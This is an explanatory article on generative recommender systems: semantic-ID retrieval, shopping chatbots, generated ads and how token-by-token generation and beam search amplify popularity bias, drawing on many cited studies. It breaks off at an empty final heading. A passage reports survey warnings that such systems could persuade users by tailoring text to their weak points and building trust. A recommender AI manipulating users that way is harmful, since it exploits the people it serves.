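# How generative recommenders amplify bias, give harmful responses and persuade users

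## What a generative recommender is

A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular user, such as products, films, posts or places to eat. A generative recommender does part of that work with a generative model, which learns patterns in data and produces new examples that resemble the data. The most familiar generative models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text. ChatGPT acts as a generative recommender when a user asks which phone to buy and it names one and gives reasons.

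In *Recommendation with Generative Models*, a book-length survey, Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024) warned that generative models can "amplify biases, create harmful responses, and be quite persuasive in altering human behavior". They use the term generative recommender broadly, for any system that combines generative AI with recommendation. These systems carry different risks, so it helps to distinguish four forms: a model that generates the code that identifies an item in a catalogue, a chatbot that names items and gives reasons to choose them, a model that writes text for an ordinary recommender, and a system that creates the content it recommends. Each would respond differently to a request such as "a birthday present for my father".

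### Conventional recommenders

A conventional recommender starts from a log of what users clicked, bought, rated or watched. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its core as a scoring function f(u, i) that estimates how well item i suits user u. The system represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from the two lists. Training adjusts the numbers until items a user chose score above items the user passed over. To recommend, the system scores the candidates, sorts them and shows the top few. Large platforms usually split this into a retrieval stage, which cuts millions of items down to a workable set of candidates, and a ranking stage, which puts those in order.

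Such a system can only show items from its catalogue, and it refers to them by arbitrary numbers. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of book #892 and movie #4200. These numbers carry no information about the items, so the system has almost no basis for recommending a new product that nobody has clicked on. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

When a customer looks for a birthday present for their father, the shop's recommender has no record of him. It uses the customer's own purchases, and perhaps some recent clicks on a gifts page, to produce a ranked row of products that people with similar histories went on to buy.

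### Generating an item's code

Generative models produce their output one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In an LLM, a token is a word or a piece of a word. To recommend products, a generative model needs a way to represent each product as tokens. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) provides one, called a semantic ID, which is a short sequence of tokens that stands for one catalogue item. The first tokens describe the item broadly, and later ones add detail.

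The IDs came from product descriptions on Amazon. A text encoder turned each item's title, price, brand and category into an embedding of 768 numbers, and a smaller network compressed that to 32. The system then found the nearest of 256 reference vectors in a codebook and used its index as the first token. It subtracted that vector from the compressed embedding, matched the remainder against a second codebook of 256, and repeated the process with a third. Each token encodes only what the earlier ones left over, so the first describes the broad kind of item and the later ones add detail. Three tokens allow about 16.8 million combinations, and a fourth separates items that still share a code. An item with the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble (10, 21, 40) more than it resembles (10, 23, 32).

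The recommender reads a user's history as a string of these codes and predicts the next one:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃ | history) = P(s₁ | history) × P(s₂ | s₁, history) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, history)

A lookup table converts the finished code back into a product. The system usually builds several partial codes at once and drops the lower-scoring ones at each step, a procedure called beam search. Dropping a partial code also drops every item whose code begins with it, as *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) points out, which is one reason popular items can gain an advantage. A wrong first token leads into the wrong branch of the tree, and according to *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the later tokens are then unlikely to recover the right item.

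Suppose that token 10 covers garden tools and token 21 covers tools for pruning. For a customer who has been looking at gardening gifts, the model might generate 10, then 21, then 35, which together identify a particular pair of secateurs. The customer sees a picture of them in a row of pictures, much as before, with no sentence arguing for them. The secateurs almost certainly exist. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), which describes such a system at YouTube, reports that fewer than 5% of the generated codes were invalid, and some other systems allow the model to complete only codes that belong to real items.

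### Chatbots that name items and argue for them

An LLM on its own has no catalogue. It has learned from web pages, reviews and forum threads, and when a user asks for a present for a father who gardens, it names products that are likely continuations of the text so far. Deldjoo, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Modern Recommender Systems Using Generative Models (Gen-RecSys)*, report that LLMs without special training do worse than conventional systems when behavioural data is plentiful, but are competitive when there is hardly any. The father's present is close to the second case, because no shop has his history, though his child can describe him in two sentences.

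A model that relies only on its training may name a product that has gone out of production or never existed. Developers reduce this risk with retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches the web or a product database and adds the results to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. This bases the answer on current sources, but it also lets whoever writes those sources influence the answer. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT was taking more of its product picks from feeds, the structured product listings that merchants supply.

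ChatGPT's shopping research feature goes through the whole sequence. OpenAI says it asks clarifying questions, researches across the internet, draws on its memory of past conversations and delivers a personalised buyer's guide within minutes. The child might answer questions about budget and the father's garden, then read a comparison of three presents and a case for one of them. Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants* lists the user's query, saved memories and custom instructions among the factors that shape which products are selected in ordinary ChatGPT search. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that product results are not ads and that the company's partnerships do not influence them. That rules out paid placement, but a brand can still do well because the training text or the retrieved pages happen to favour it.

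### Text written around an ordinary recommender

In many systems, a conventional recommender still chooses the items and a language model writes text to accompany them, most often an explanation. Researchers often train models for this on customer reviews, since reviews tend to record why somebody bought a product. The child looking for a present sees the same row of products, but the secateurs now have a line under them such as "light, and easy on older hands". That line may have little to do with why the secateurs ranked high, because one model computed a score from behavioural data and another wrote a plausible sentence afterwards.

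A language model can also write text before the recommender chooses items, condensing a customer's history into a short profile ("buys mid-priced garden and kitchen tools, often as gifts") for the recommender to use. In the monograph, Deldjoo and colleagues see an advantage in this because people could read their profiles and ask for changes, such as leaving out their age. They also note that a readable profile is an easier target for an attacker. Some developers use generative models only to create training data, such as synthetic clicks for products that have none, and Hou and colleagues count this as generative recommendation too.

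These forms can overlap. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has tested a model that generates both the semantic ID of a video and the text of the notification inviting a user to watch it. *PushDualGen* (2026) describes a 14-day trial of about 150 million users, half of them on the new system.

### Content made to order

All of these systems recommend items that someone else made. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that also makes the video. It gives each existing video two sets of codes, one for content (people, objects, topics) and one for creative style (rhythm, atmosphere). A recommender predicts which codes a user would respond to next. The system passes these codes to a language model, rather than using them to look up the nearest existing video as a conventional system would. The language model writes shot-by-shot instructions,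 and three software agents then plan the visuals, sound and effects. For advertising, the instructions also include details of the product. Users' reactions are fed back into training as the main objective, with video quality and fit to the predicted interest as constraints.

Someone who had lingered over gardening clips might therefore see a generated advert for secateurs, in a pace and style predicted to suit them. Finished videos are stored by code and reused to spread the cost of making them, so they are probably tailored to a type of taste more often than to one person. Cheng and colleagues tested the system with adverts on a platform that has more than 400 million daily users. Advertising revenue was up to 1.87% higher than with a baseline that was also generative but chose among existing videos.

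### Where people meet these systems

By late 2026, generative recommenders are ordinary consumer products. According to OpenAI's March announcement, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), users can browse products visually and compare options inside the conversation. The company says hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to find, understand and compare products. Product advice is still a small share of overall chatbot use. Bennett (2026), in *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*, reported a National Retail Federation survey in which 49% of consumers planned to use AI to help with holiday purchases. The survey does not show how many of them will buy what the AI suggests.

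Retailers run their own assistants. Amazon called its assistant Rufus until May 2026 and now calls it Alexa for Shopping. It helped over 300 million customers in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Amazon says it combines several LLMs with the company's catalogue, customer reviews, shoppers' questions and answers, and information from the web. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported its launch to US customers in the app, on the website and on Echo devices, with no paid membership required. Search engines may now also show a written answer with named products above the links, for example when someone searches for "best present for a gardener".

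People who watch short videos are less likely to notice that a generative model helps choose them. YouTube uses generated semantic IDs to find candidates for both long videos and Shorts, according to He and colleagues. At Kwai Brazil, another short-video service, 57% of what the feed displays comes from generative retrieval, according to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026). On both services, other models then rank the candidates, so the generative model strongly influences what a viewer might see but does not determine it alone. Semantic IDs are also used in systems that generate nothing. Li and colleagues cite Google, Kuaishou and Meta, which feed the IDs into conventional ranking models as an additional description of each item.

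### The 2024 warning and its basis

The monograph's chapter on evaluation ends with the warning about bias, harmful responses and persuasion as a reason to study safety, and the next chapter explains the mechanisms. Models learn from data that already contain social biases. A system that writes new material can produce something no editor or merchant approved, and it is then unclear who is responsible for it. According to the monograph, the system could also persuade users because it can tailor its writing to a person's interests and weak points, may hold a lot of data about that person, and can build trust in conversation while adjusting to each reply.

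These arguments are based on how the systems work, and in 2024 there was little direct evidence for them. Bias had the most evidence of the three, since researchers had already built a benchmark showing that LLMs' music and film recommendations differed by traits such as gender and race. For persuasion, Deldjoo and colleagues relied mostly on studies of older recommenders and on research into AI-written messages in general. They called the long-term effects on fairness and on the diversity of information underexplored, and asked for studies that follow users over time.

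A year later, in *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*, Deldjoo, Mehta and colleagues (2025) separated old problems that generation makes worse from new ones. The old problems include bias, leaks of private information and the narrowing of choice. The problems they class as new are invented items, persuasion, and explanations that contradict one another or fail to account for what the user said earlier. They propose that every evaluation state what output it examines, why, how, by which measure, at which stage of the system and for whose benefit, and that it test for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together.

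The paper's invented example shows why the item and the text need separate checks. A user wants an eco-friendly European destination for under $500 with good public transport. One answer recommends Copenhagen at $800 and describes it honestly, but the trip is over budget. Another recommends Berlin at $450, which fits the request, but its text includes a sneer at "third-world cities". A conventional accuracy score would not penalize the Berlin answer. The paper bases its argument on existing literature and reports no new experiments.

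Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into the division between old and new. The monograph cited research from 2012 and 2013 on persuasion and manipulation by ordinary recommenders, and argued that generation amplifies a problem the field already knew about, which seems the better reading. Shops have always arranged their shelves to sell, and a conventional recommender does the same with a ranked list. The newer element is that the system can talk with a customer and answer their doubts about the secateurs one by one.

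## What counts as bias and as amplification

A generative recommender amplifies bias if its output is biased and is more biased than whatever it is compared with. "Bias" can mean skew in the data, skew in the output, or unfairness. Data are skewed when a few items, sellers or groups make up most of the records, for example when most purchases in a shop's log are of famous brands. Output is skewed when a few items, sellers or groups get most of the recommendations. Anyone with the records can check for both kinds of skew by counting. Calling a skew unfair is a judgement that it wrongs somebody. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, point out that a gender skew is natural when a system recommends clothes but undesirable when it recommends job postings.

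A jobs site that learned from decades of discriminatory hiring could be unfair without amplifying bias, if it reproduced the pattern exactly. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, defines amplification as the difference between a trained model's bias and the bias in its training data. Researchers can measure this difference without deciding whether groups should receive equal treatment. Recommender researchers also use baselines other than the training data, so one paper can report amplification and another a reduction without contradicting each other.

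### Three baselines

Suppose one brand accounts for 40% of a shop's past purchases of garden tools, and three rivals account for 20% each. The shop's old recommender gave the leading brand 70% of recommendations, and a new generative one gives it 60%. Customers who browse without recommendations later buy the brand 50% of the time. In each case, the rivals split the rest equally.

| Baseline | Leading brand's share | Difference | Ratio | Slope |
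|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past purchases (training data) | 40% | +20 points | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Later choices without recommendations | 50% | +10 points | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| The old recommender | 70% | −10 points | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The new system gives the brand a larger lead than it has in the data but a smaller one than the previous system did, so a press release could accurately say either that it amplifies the lead or that it reduces it.

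The difference is the leading brand's 60% share of the new recommendations minus its baseline share, and the ratio is 60% divided by that baseline share. A ratio can make a small change look large, because a brand that goes from 1% to 3% has tripled its share but gained only two points. Tsintzou and colleagues use "bias disparity", which is the ratio minus one, or 0.5 for the new system measured against past purchases. The slope uses all four brands. It is the slope of the line when each brand's share of the new recommendations is plotted against its baseline share, and a slope of 1 means that the two are in proportion. The leader's share is 20 points higher than a rival's in past purchases and 46.7 points higher in the new recommendations, so the slope is 46.7/20, or about 2.3. The old recommender's slope against past purchases is 3.

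Comparing a model's output with its training data shows whether the model has added skew of its own, but the comparison is hard to do well. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) measured how far pictures of 62 occupations from the image generator Stable Diffusion departed from an even split of men and women. At first the generated images seemed 12.57 points more lopsided than the training images. But captions in the training data often mentioned gender ("female mechanic"), and the test prompts never did. When the researchers used only captions that resembled the prompts and left gender out, the gap fell to 4.35 points. When they prompted the model with the training captions themselves, it fell to 0.68. A test of recommenders could go wrong in the same way, for instance by comparing answers about cheap secateurs with purchases of all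 secateurs. Chatbots are harder still to test because their training data are largely web text, which outsiders usually cannot inspect, so researchers use ratings or sales as a stand-in.

The second baseline, users' later choices, comes closer to what people want. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a small language model on about 20 million reading sessions from Nikkei's Japanese news site, then gave it one headline at a time and had it generate the next one. For 193,815 starting headlines, the articles that readers most often opened next had 101,026 different titles, while the model produced only 20,689. This is strong evidence of narrowing in this one system. However, Ishihara always took the model's most likely output, and a system that sampled from its options would probably vary more. Ishihara also trained the model on these sessions,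 so the test does not separate the first baseline from the second.

Logged choices also depend on what a site has already shown people. A recommender that favours popular items can therefore score well in tests on old logs just because those items got more clicks. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a popularity bias in the test itself, and examines whether LLM judgements of items with no recorded feedback can reduce it.

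The replaced system is the natural baseline for a company deciding whether to switch and for a regulator asking what the switch changed. But if the old system was very biased, the new one can compare well with it and still be biased.

### The 2024 study of popularity bias

Much of this research concerns popularity bias, the tendency to recommend the most popular items more than a stated baseline justifies. There was reason to expect strong popularity bias in LLMs, since people write far more about famous films than obscure ones. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) tested this at Amazon in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, after first considering how best to measure the bias.

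They rejected the view that any tendency to recommend popular items more often is a bias. In their view it is acceptable if those items are more relevant to the user, and the trouble starts when recommendations are more popular than the user's own taste. They wanted a measure that settles down as data accumulate, equals zero when recommendations match the user's history, treats too popular and too obscure alike, responds more to changes among obscure items than among hits, and rises whenever a recommended item becomes more popular. Their answer was the log popularity difference:

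bias = average of log(popularity) over recommended films − average of log(popularity) over films the user has watched

A film's popularity is the number of ratings it has received. The measure uses the logarithm of this number because a few blockbusters collect so many ratings that a plain average may never stabilise.

The experiment used MovieLens 10M, a public set of 10 million film ratings. Lichtenberg and colleagues gave four LLMs, without further training, a user's viewing history and asked each to recommend ten films. They compared the recommendations with those of two conventional methods, UserKNN, which draws on users with similar histories, and ItemKNN, which draws on films with similar audiences. The hit rate below is how often the top ten included a film that the researchers had held back from the user's record.

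| Recommender | Popularity bias | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| ItemKNN | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| UserKNN | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.1% |

All four LLMs recommended films more popular than those in the user's history, so they amplified popularity bias relative to that baseline. With natural logarithms, GPT-4's 0.39 means that a typical recommendation had about 1.5 times as many ratings as a typical film the user had watched. For UserKNN, the figure was about 1.9. Three of the four LLMs were less biased than either conventional method, and GPT-3.5 fell between the two conventional methods. But the LLMs were also far less accurate, and the random recommender shows that a system can easily avoid popular films if it doesn't have to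 be accurate. The LLMs' lower accuracy was partly because they had only one person's history, while the conventional methods had everyone's.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by prompting the models to match the popularity of what the user had watched. GPT-4's bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.34, and its hit rate fell from 8.1% to 6.5%. Claude 2.1's bias halved to 0.18, and its hit rate fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. Another prompt asked for indie, niche or less well-known films. GPT-4's bias then fell to −0.97, meaning it recommended films much less popular than those users usually watched, and its hit rate fell to 0.5%. Some of that drop in hit rate may be an artefact, because a good obscure film counted as a failure if it was missing from the MovieLens catalogue.

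### What later work has found

These models are now several generations old, but the mixed pattern has persisted. *Beyond Utility* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven LLMs with six conventional models on four datasets and found the LLMs better at novelty, measured partly by the share of recommendations from the less popular 80% of items. The LLMs had to choose from a supplied list, which limits how far they can default to well-known items. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs used without special training often have weaker popularity bias than conventional systems but can still amplify existing biases.

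How biased a generative recommender appears depends heavily on which system it is compared with. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT with ten conventional recommenders. The books GPT-4 recommended had an average of 40 recorded interactions each, compared with 44 for the most accurate method that learns from other users' behaviour and 7 for the most accurate one that matches items by genre and author. ChatGPT, which could plausibly have replaced either method, was therefore slightly less biased towards popular books than the first and much more biased than the second.

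Whether a recommender counts as biased also depends on the measure. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) groups existing measures by whether they capture the average popularity of recommended items, the concentration of recommendations on a few items, or the gap between a user's recommendations and that user's history. In Di Palma and colleagues' film data, GPT-4 was slightly less biased than the most accurate conventional method by the first measure, with an average popularity of 96 interactions against 100. It was more biased by the second, because it recommended 553 different films against the conventional method's 744.

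Results on film data need particular caution because a model may have memorised the test data, and it may then behave differently on a shop's private catalogue. According to *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026), GPT-4o could retrieve about 81% of the items sampled from MovieLens-1M, a smaller dataset related to the one in the 2024 study.

Amplification also depends on what the LLM does in the system. In *EchoTrace* (2026), two systems that used an LLM to create data for a recommender widened the popularity gap on all three datasets. A system in which the LLM recommended items directly kept the gap level or narrowed it slightly, possibly because the LLM invented some of the items.

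Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, state that LLM recommenders amplify popularity bias. Their experiments only compare prompts on the same models, so they cannot show that LLMs are worse than conventional recommenders. They do complicate the 2024 finding on accuracy, because they show that describing the user's taste in the prompt can reduce the bias without reducing accuracy. Asking for "diversity" mostly produced other popular films. With Alibaba's Qwen-max, a prompt that also described whether the user leaned towards popular or niche films raised the share of niche films recommended to at least one user from 1.3% to 6.2%, and raised a score for ranking a relevant film near the top from 0.078 to 0.452.

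### Hard cases

A brand may be popular because it is good. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) distinguishes two ways popularity can affect a recommendation. It shapes what a user has come across and bought, which is part of that person's real history and should stay. It can also draw the model towards whatever people discuss most, even when nothing the user has done supports that choice. The paper aims to remove only this second influence. For the secateurs, one could hide the brand name, leave the specifications and reviews in place, and see whether they still rank first.

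A stereotype may be accurate on average. In Tsintzou and colleagues' study of action and romance films in MovieLens, a score of 1 meant that a group chose a genre as often as random picking would. Women chose romance more than men did, scoring 1.03 to men's 0.58, but 1.03 is almost neutral, so a woman's gender would be a poor reason for an assistant to offer her romances. The study's conventional recommender amplified men's avoidance of romance, lowering their score to 0.28, but reversed women's slight preference for it, lowering their score to 0.85. Other work on conventional methods, including Mansoury and Burke's *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation* (2019) and *Crank up the volume* (2019), also allows for both amplification and its reverse. An accurate group average is little reason for a system to ignore information about the individual, and for job postings even a skew that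 matches the data can be unfair. Demographic audits test whether a trait alone changes a system's answer.

Schirmer and colleagues found that a conventional recommender gave users who prefer mainstream items too few of them. On three of four datasets, its recommendations were less popular overall than the items in users' own histories. Pushing everyone towards niche items more than doubled the mismatch between recommendations and personal taste on two datasets. Adjusting recommendations for each user separately, towards either popular or niche items as needed, reduced the mismatch by 4% to 16% on all four. Schwöbel worked on both this study and the 2024 one. The later paper criticises the earlier one's measure for comparing only averages, which means that someone who watches blockbusters and obscure documentaries can get the same score as someone who watches neither.

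### Whether favouring known brands is unfair

There is a good argument that favouring known brands serves consumers, because a well-known product has more reviews and carries less risk of an unpleasant surprise. Favouring them can also make recommendations more accurate. If a system must name one product and knows nothing about the customer, always naming the brand with 40% of purchases matches the customer's choice 40% of the time. Naming brands in proportion to their sales (40%, 20%, 20%, 20%) matches it only 28% of the time. The more accurate policy gives one brand every recommendation, so optimising for accuracy alone can produce a large amplification relative to the data.

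Popularity reflects past exposure as well as quality, and measuring accuracy on past purchases does not separate the two. Favouring popular items also harms people other than the buyer. Schirmer and colleagues note that streaming services generally pay musicians by how much people listen to them, so an artist whom the system rarely recommends loses income, and women are already under-represented. New and niche suppliers may be unable to enter a market, according to Lichtenberg and colleagues. Repeated training can make both effects worse.

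Deldjoo and colleagues distinguish parity-based definitions of fairness, which equalise some outcome across groups, from substantive ones, which draw on wider ideas of justice. They note that a system often cannot satisfy every reasonable criterion at once. In the garden tools example, equal exposure would give each brand 25% of recommendations, exposure in proportion to sales would give the leader 40%, and always recommending the most likely choice would give it 100%. The consumer argument is persuasive for a £20 pair of secateurs, provided that people still prefer the brand when its rivals are just as visible. It is much weaker for job candidates or musicians, because recommendations help determine who earns a living.

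## Why token-by-token generation favours popular items

A generative recommender that uses semantic IDs builds each ID one token at a time, such as 10, 21 and 35 for the secateurs. The item's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A conventional recommender gives each item a single score, but here a little-known pair of secateurs has to compete at several steps, usually against tokens that lead to best-sellers. Popular items can gain an advantage when engineers build the IDs, when the model learns from past purchases, and when software searches for the most likely IDs.

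### Skew in the item codes

Semantic IDs give similar items a shared token, so purchases of any of those items make the token more common in the training data. *CRAB* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Walmart, measures a token's popularity by the number of past interactions with all the items that carry it. If the best-selling garden tools are mostly for pruning, token 21 appears in training far more often than the token for soil sieves, and the model becomes more likely to generate 21.

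Chen and colleagues compared two generative models with SASRec, a widely used conventional model that predicts the next item from a user's history. The generative models recommended the most popular 20% of items 6.7% and 7.2% more often, a modest difference. The researchers then split the most overloaded tokens into up to three new ones and trained the model further. Bias, measured relative to past interactions, fell by 13% to 17%, depending on the measure and the dataset, and accuracy hardly changed. Overloaded tokens are therefore one cause of the skew, but most of it remained after the split.

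Other choices in building the IDs also affect tail items. In the usual construction, each token encodes what the earlier tokens left out. In *ReSID* (2026), Zou, Xing and colleagues at Alibaba's international shopping business compared this with a parallel construction, which divides an item's embedding into sections and encodes each one separately. Both versions allowed the same number of IDs. When the item a user went on to choose was a tail item, the parallel version had it among its top 200 candidates 13.0% of the time, against 8.6% for the usual one. Zou and colleagues argue that head items already dominate the early tokens, and that this dominance carries into the later tokens when each depends on what the earlier ones left out. *Rethinking Item Tokenization in Generative Recommenders* (2026) found on Yelp data that a different way of dividing IDs into tokens gave tail items more exposure,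 while head items' exposure stayed about the same.

Some tokens are also poorly trained before the recommender exists. When software learns the codebook, each item adjusts only the reference vector nearest to it. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FineSID* that rarely chosen vectors get little training, which makes different items more likely to get the same ID.

### What the model learns from past purchases

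Most of these recommenders learn by maximum likelihood. For each purchase in the log, training tries to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = −log P(s₁ | history) − log P(s₂ | s₁, history) − log P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, history)

The loss is small if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens of the item the user chose next. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

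Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, work out what this does to individual tokens. The model represents the user's history as one vector and each token as another, and a token becomes more probable as its vector aligns with the user's. After each example, training moves every token's vector in proportion to one of two quantities, where P is the probability the model gave that token:

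- (1 − P) × the user's vector, if the token was the right answer
- −P × the user's vector, if it was not

Each training update moves the correct token's representation towards the user's and moves every other token's away. Best-sellers' tokens are often correct, but a token used only by tail items is almost always incorrect, so nearly all of its updates push it away from users. Yin and colleagues call this gradient starvation, after the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update.

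This explains why tail tokens get low probabilities, but low probabilities are correct for items that people rarely buy. Suppose that among users with similar histories, a token is the right answer once in 1,000 examples, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. The one correct example pulls the token towards those users with a weight of 0.999. The other 999 examples each push it away with a weight of 0.001, which also adds up to 0.999, so the two cancel out. Yin and colleagues' derivation drops the pull, on the grounds that a tail token is almost never the right answer, and without the pull the token can only move away. In practice, training may well leave tail tokens below their proper share, for instance because a handful of purchases is too few to learn which users would buy the item. The derivation does not prove this, so the evidence has to come from measurements.

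Yin and colleagues tested three generative recommenders on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, art supplies and video games, and counted the most popular 20% of products as head items. One recommender, LC-Rec, fine-tunes an LLM to output semantic IDs. It recommended 24,212 head items and 560 tail items, so 97.7% of its recommendations were head items. (The counts add up to the number of users in the instruments data, so they probably cover one recommendation per user.) The researchers also hid each user's next purchase and checked whether it appeared in the system's top ten. With LC-Rec, it appeared up to 45 times as often when it was a head item. For tail items in the instruments data, it appeared 0.4% of the time.

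Only part of that 97.7% is amplification, because head items also account for most purchases. In the instruments data, head items' share of LC-Rec's top-ten lists was about 34 percentage points higher than their share of users' histories. When Yin and colleagues increased the underlying LLM from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, the excess fell only from 35.5 points to 31.4, and the success rate for tail items rose only from 0.2% to 0.9%.

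The comparison included no conventional recommender, so it cannot show that generative recommenders favour popular items more than conventional ones do. Chen and colleagues' 7% figure is better evidence on that point. Some LLMs that name films in plain text favour popular items less than conventional systems do.

Yin and colleagues analysed only maximum-likelihood training. Some developers now add a stage called on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies a training signal for each token the recommender generates. According to *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the recommender inherits the teacher's bias towards popular items and amplifies it with every round.

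### How small disadvantages compound

Second, Yin and colleagues argue that a small disadvantage at each token multiplies over the whole ID. They define a branching point as a step where a token leading to a tail item competes with one leading to head items.

Suppose that a model reaches a niche pair of secateurs by choosing the niche branch over the popular one at three branching points, and that past customers split evenly at each. The niche pair's true probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the model inflates the odds of the popular branch by a factor of 1.5 each time, even odds become 1.5 to 1, and the niche token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The niche pair's probability is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, about half its true value. A best-seller on the popular branch at all three points would get 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The model therefore makes the best-seller 3.4 times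 as likely as the niche pair, although the two were equally likely in the data.

The paper states a stronger result:

P(tail item, model) ≤ P(tail item, data) / γᶻ

Here γ is the smallest factor by which the model inflates the odds, and z is the number of branching points. In the example, the formula gives the niche pair a maximum probability of 12.5% / 1.5³, or 3.7%. Its actual probability is 6.4%, so the bound does not hold.

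The error is in the appendix's claim, stated without derivation, that multiplying the head token's odds over the tail token by γ divides the tail token's probability by at least γ. This is true only if the head token's probability does not rise, but with just two branches, the head token gains whatever the tail token loses. Dividing by γ therefore gives a lower bound on the tail token's probability, whereas the paper treats it as an upper bound. For example, if the tail token starts at 0.5 and γ is 1.5, dividing gives 0.33, but the correct probability is 0.4. The formula is nearly exact for tokens that were rare to begin with. If the tail token starts at 1%, its correct new probability is 0.669%, and dividing by 1.5 gives 0.667%.

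The qualitative claim still holds, because each additional branching point with inflated odds lowers the tail item's probability further. The size of the effect depends on γ, which Yin and colleagues assume to be greater than 1 but do not measure.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured popularity skew token by token in *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking*. They tested TIGER, the semantic-ID system that Rajput and colleagues introduced in 2023, on Amazon video game data. For each position in the ID, they compared how often TIGER chose tokens from the most popular group with how often those tokens occurred in the test data. They report amplification of 160% for the first token, 200% for the second, 300% for the third and 325% for the fourth. The paper's overall figure, "246% times amplification", is the average of these four numbers. It probably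 means that popular tokens appeared about two and a half times as often as in the test data, rather than 246% more often. Accuracy also fell, with the correct token among the model's five most likely choices 12.3% of the time at the first position and 10.0% at the second.

In this test, the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so earlier mistakes do not explain the growth in skew. But they counted only the token the model chose. Some of the measured amplification may come from always taking the top option, like the shop that always names its leading brand, rather than from anything the model learned wrongly. Customers would see the same narrow list in either case, but the remedies would differ.

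### What the search discards

A large catalogue has too many items for the system to compute every item's probability, so it uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of partial IDs at each step. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, which makes their answers more varied. *xGR* (2025) explains that recommenders avoid this because random picks can miss likely items or produce codes that belong to no item.

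Beam search can drop the most probable title if its first word is less probable than others. In an example from *BEAR* (2026), the first word is "A" with a probability of 45%, "The" with 30% and "Bocchi" with 25%. A search that keeps two options drops "Bocchi", even though "Bocchi the Rock!" has a probability of 23%, higher than any other single title. The probabilities of "A" and "The" are each split among many titles.

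Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the general problem in *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail*. The probability of a partial ID is the sum of the probabilities of all the items whose IDs begin with it, plus any probability assigned to invalid codes. A partial ID that leads to one well-matched niche product can therefore have a lower probability than one that leads to several moderately suitable best-sellers. In their tests on Amazon products and music listening, the search kept 50 partial IDs at a time, and only 5% to 12% of the long-tail items that users went on to choose were among the final candidates.

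A wider search hardly helped. On Amazon's industrial supplies, widening it from 50 partial IDs to 75 raised that share from 11.9% to 14.5%, but the number of correct tail items in the top ten fell from 96 to 95. The researchers then gave the model 25 extra tail items per user, chosen because other customers had bought them together with items in the user's history. This added the right item in 135 cases, but the model ranked none of the 135 in its top ten, because the same probabilities that had excluded tail items from the search also put them at the bottom of the ranking.

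Zou and colleagues tracked the losses step by step, using six-token IDs and a search that kept 20 partial IDs. After two tokens, the search had dropped 62.5% of the tail items that users would go on to choose. By the end, it had dropped 90.2% of them, compared with 58.7% of the head items users would choose. The search therefore loses many popular items too. *Understanding Semantic IDs* found a similar loss without separating head from tail items. By the last semantic token, TIGER had kept only 29.9% of the correct items that had been plausible recommendations before it began narrowing the candidates.

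In the industrial supplies data, raising the scores of tail tokens during the search would also lift best-sellers, because 99.97% of tail items shared their first token with at least one head item. Huang and colleagues had more success when they left the search unchanged, added items from purchase records, as in their experiment, and also used those records in the ranking. The share of correct tail items in the top ten rose by 2.5 to 13.3 percentage points, and overall accuracy stayed level or improved, but each request took 11% to 16% longer.

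### Ghost tokens and look-alike lists

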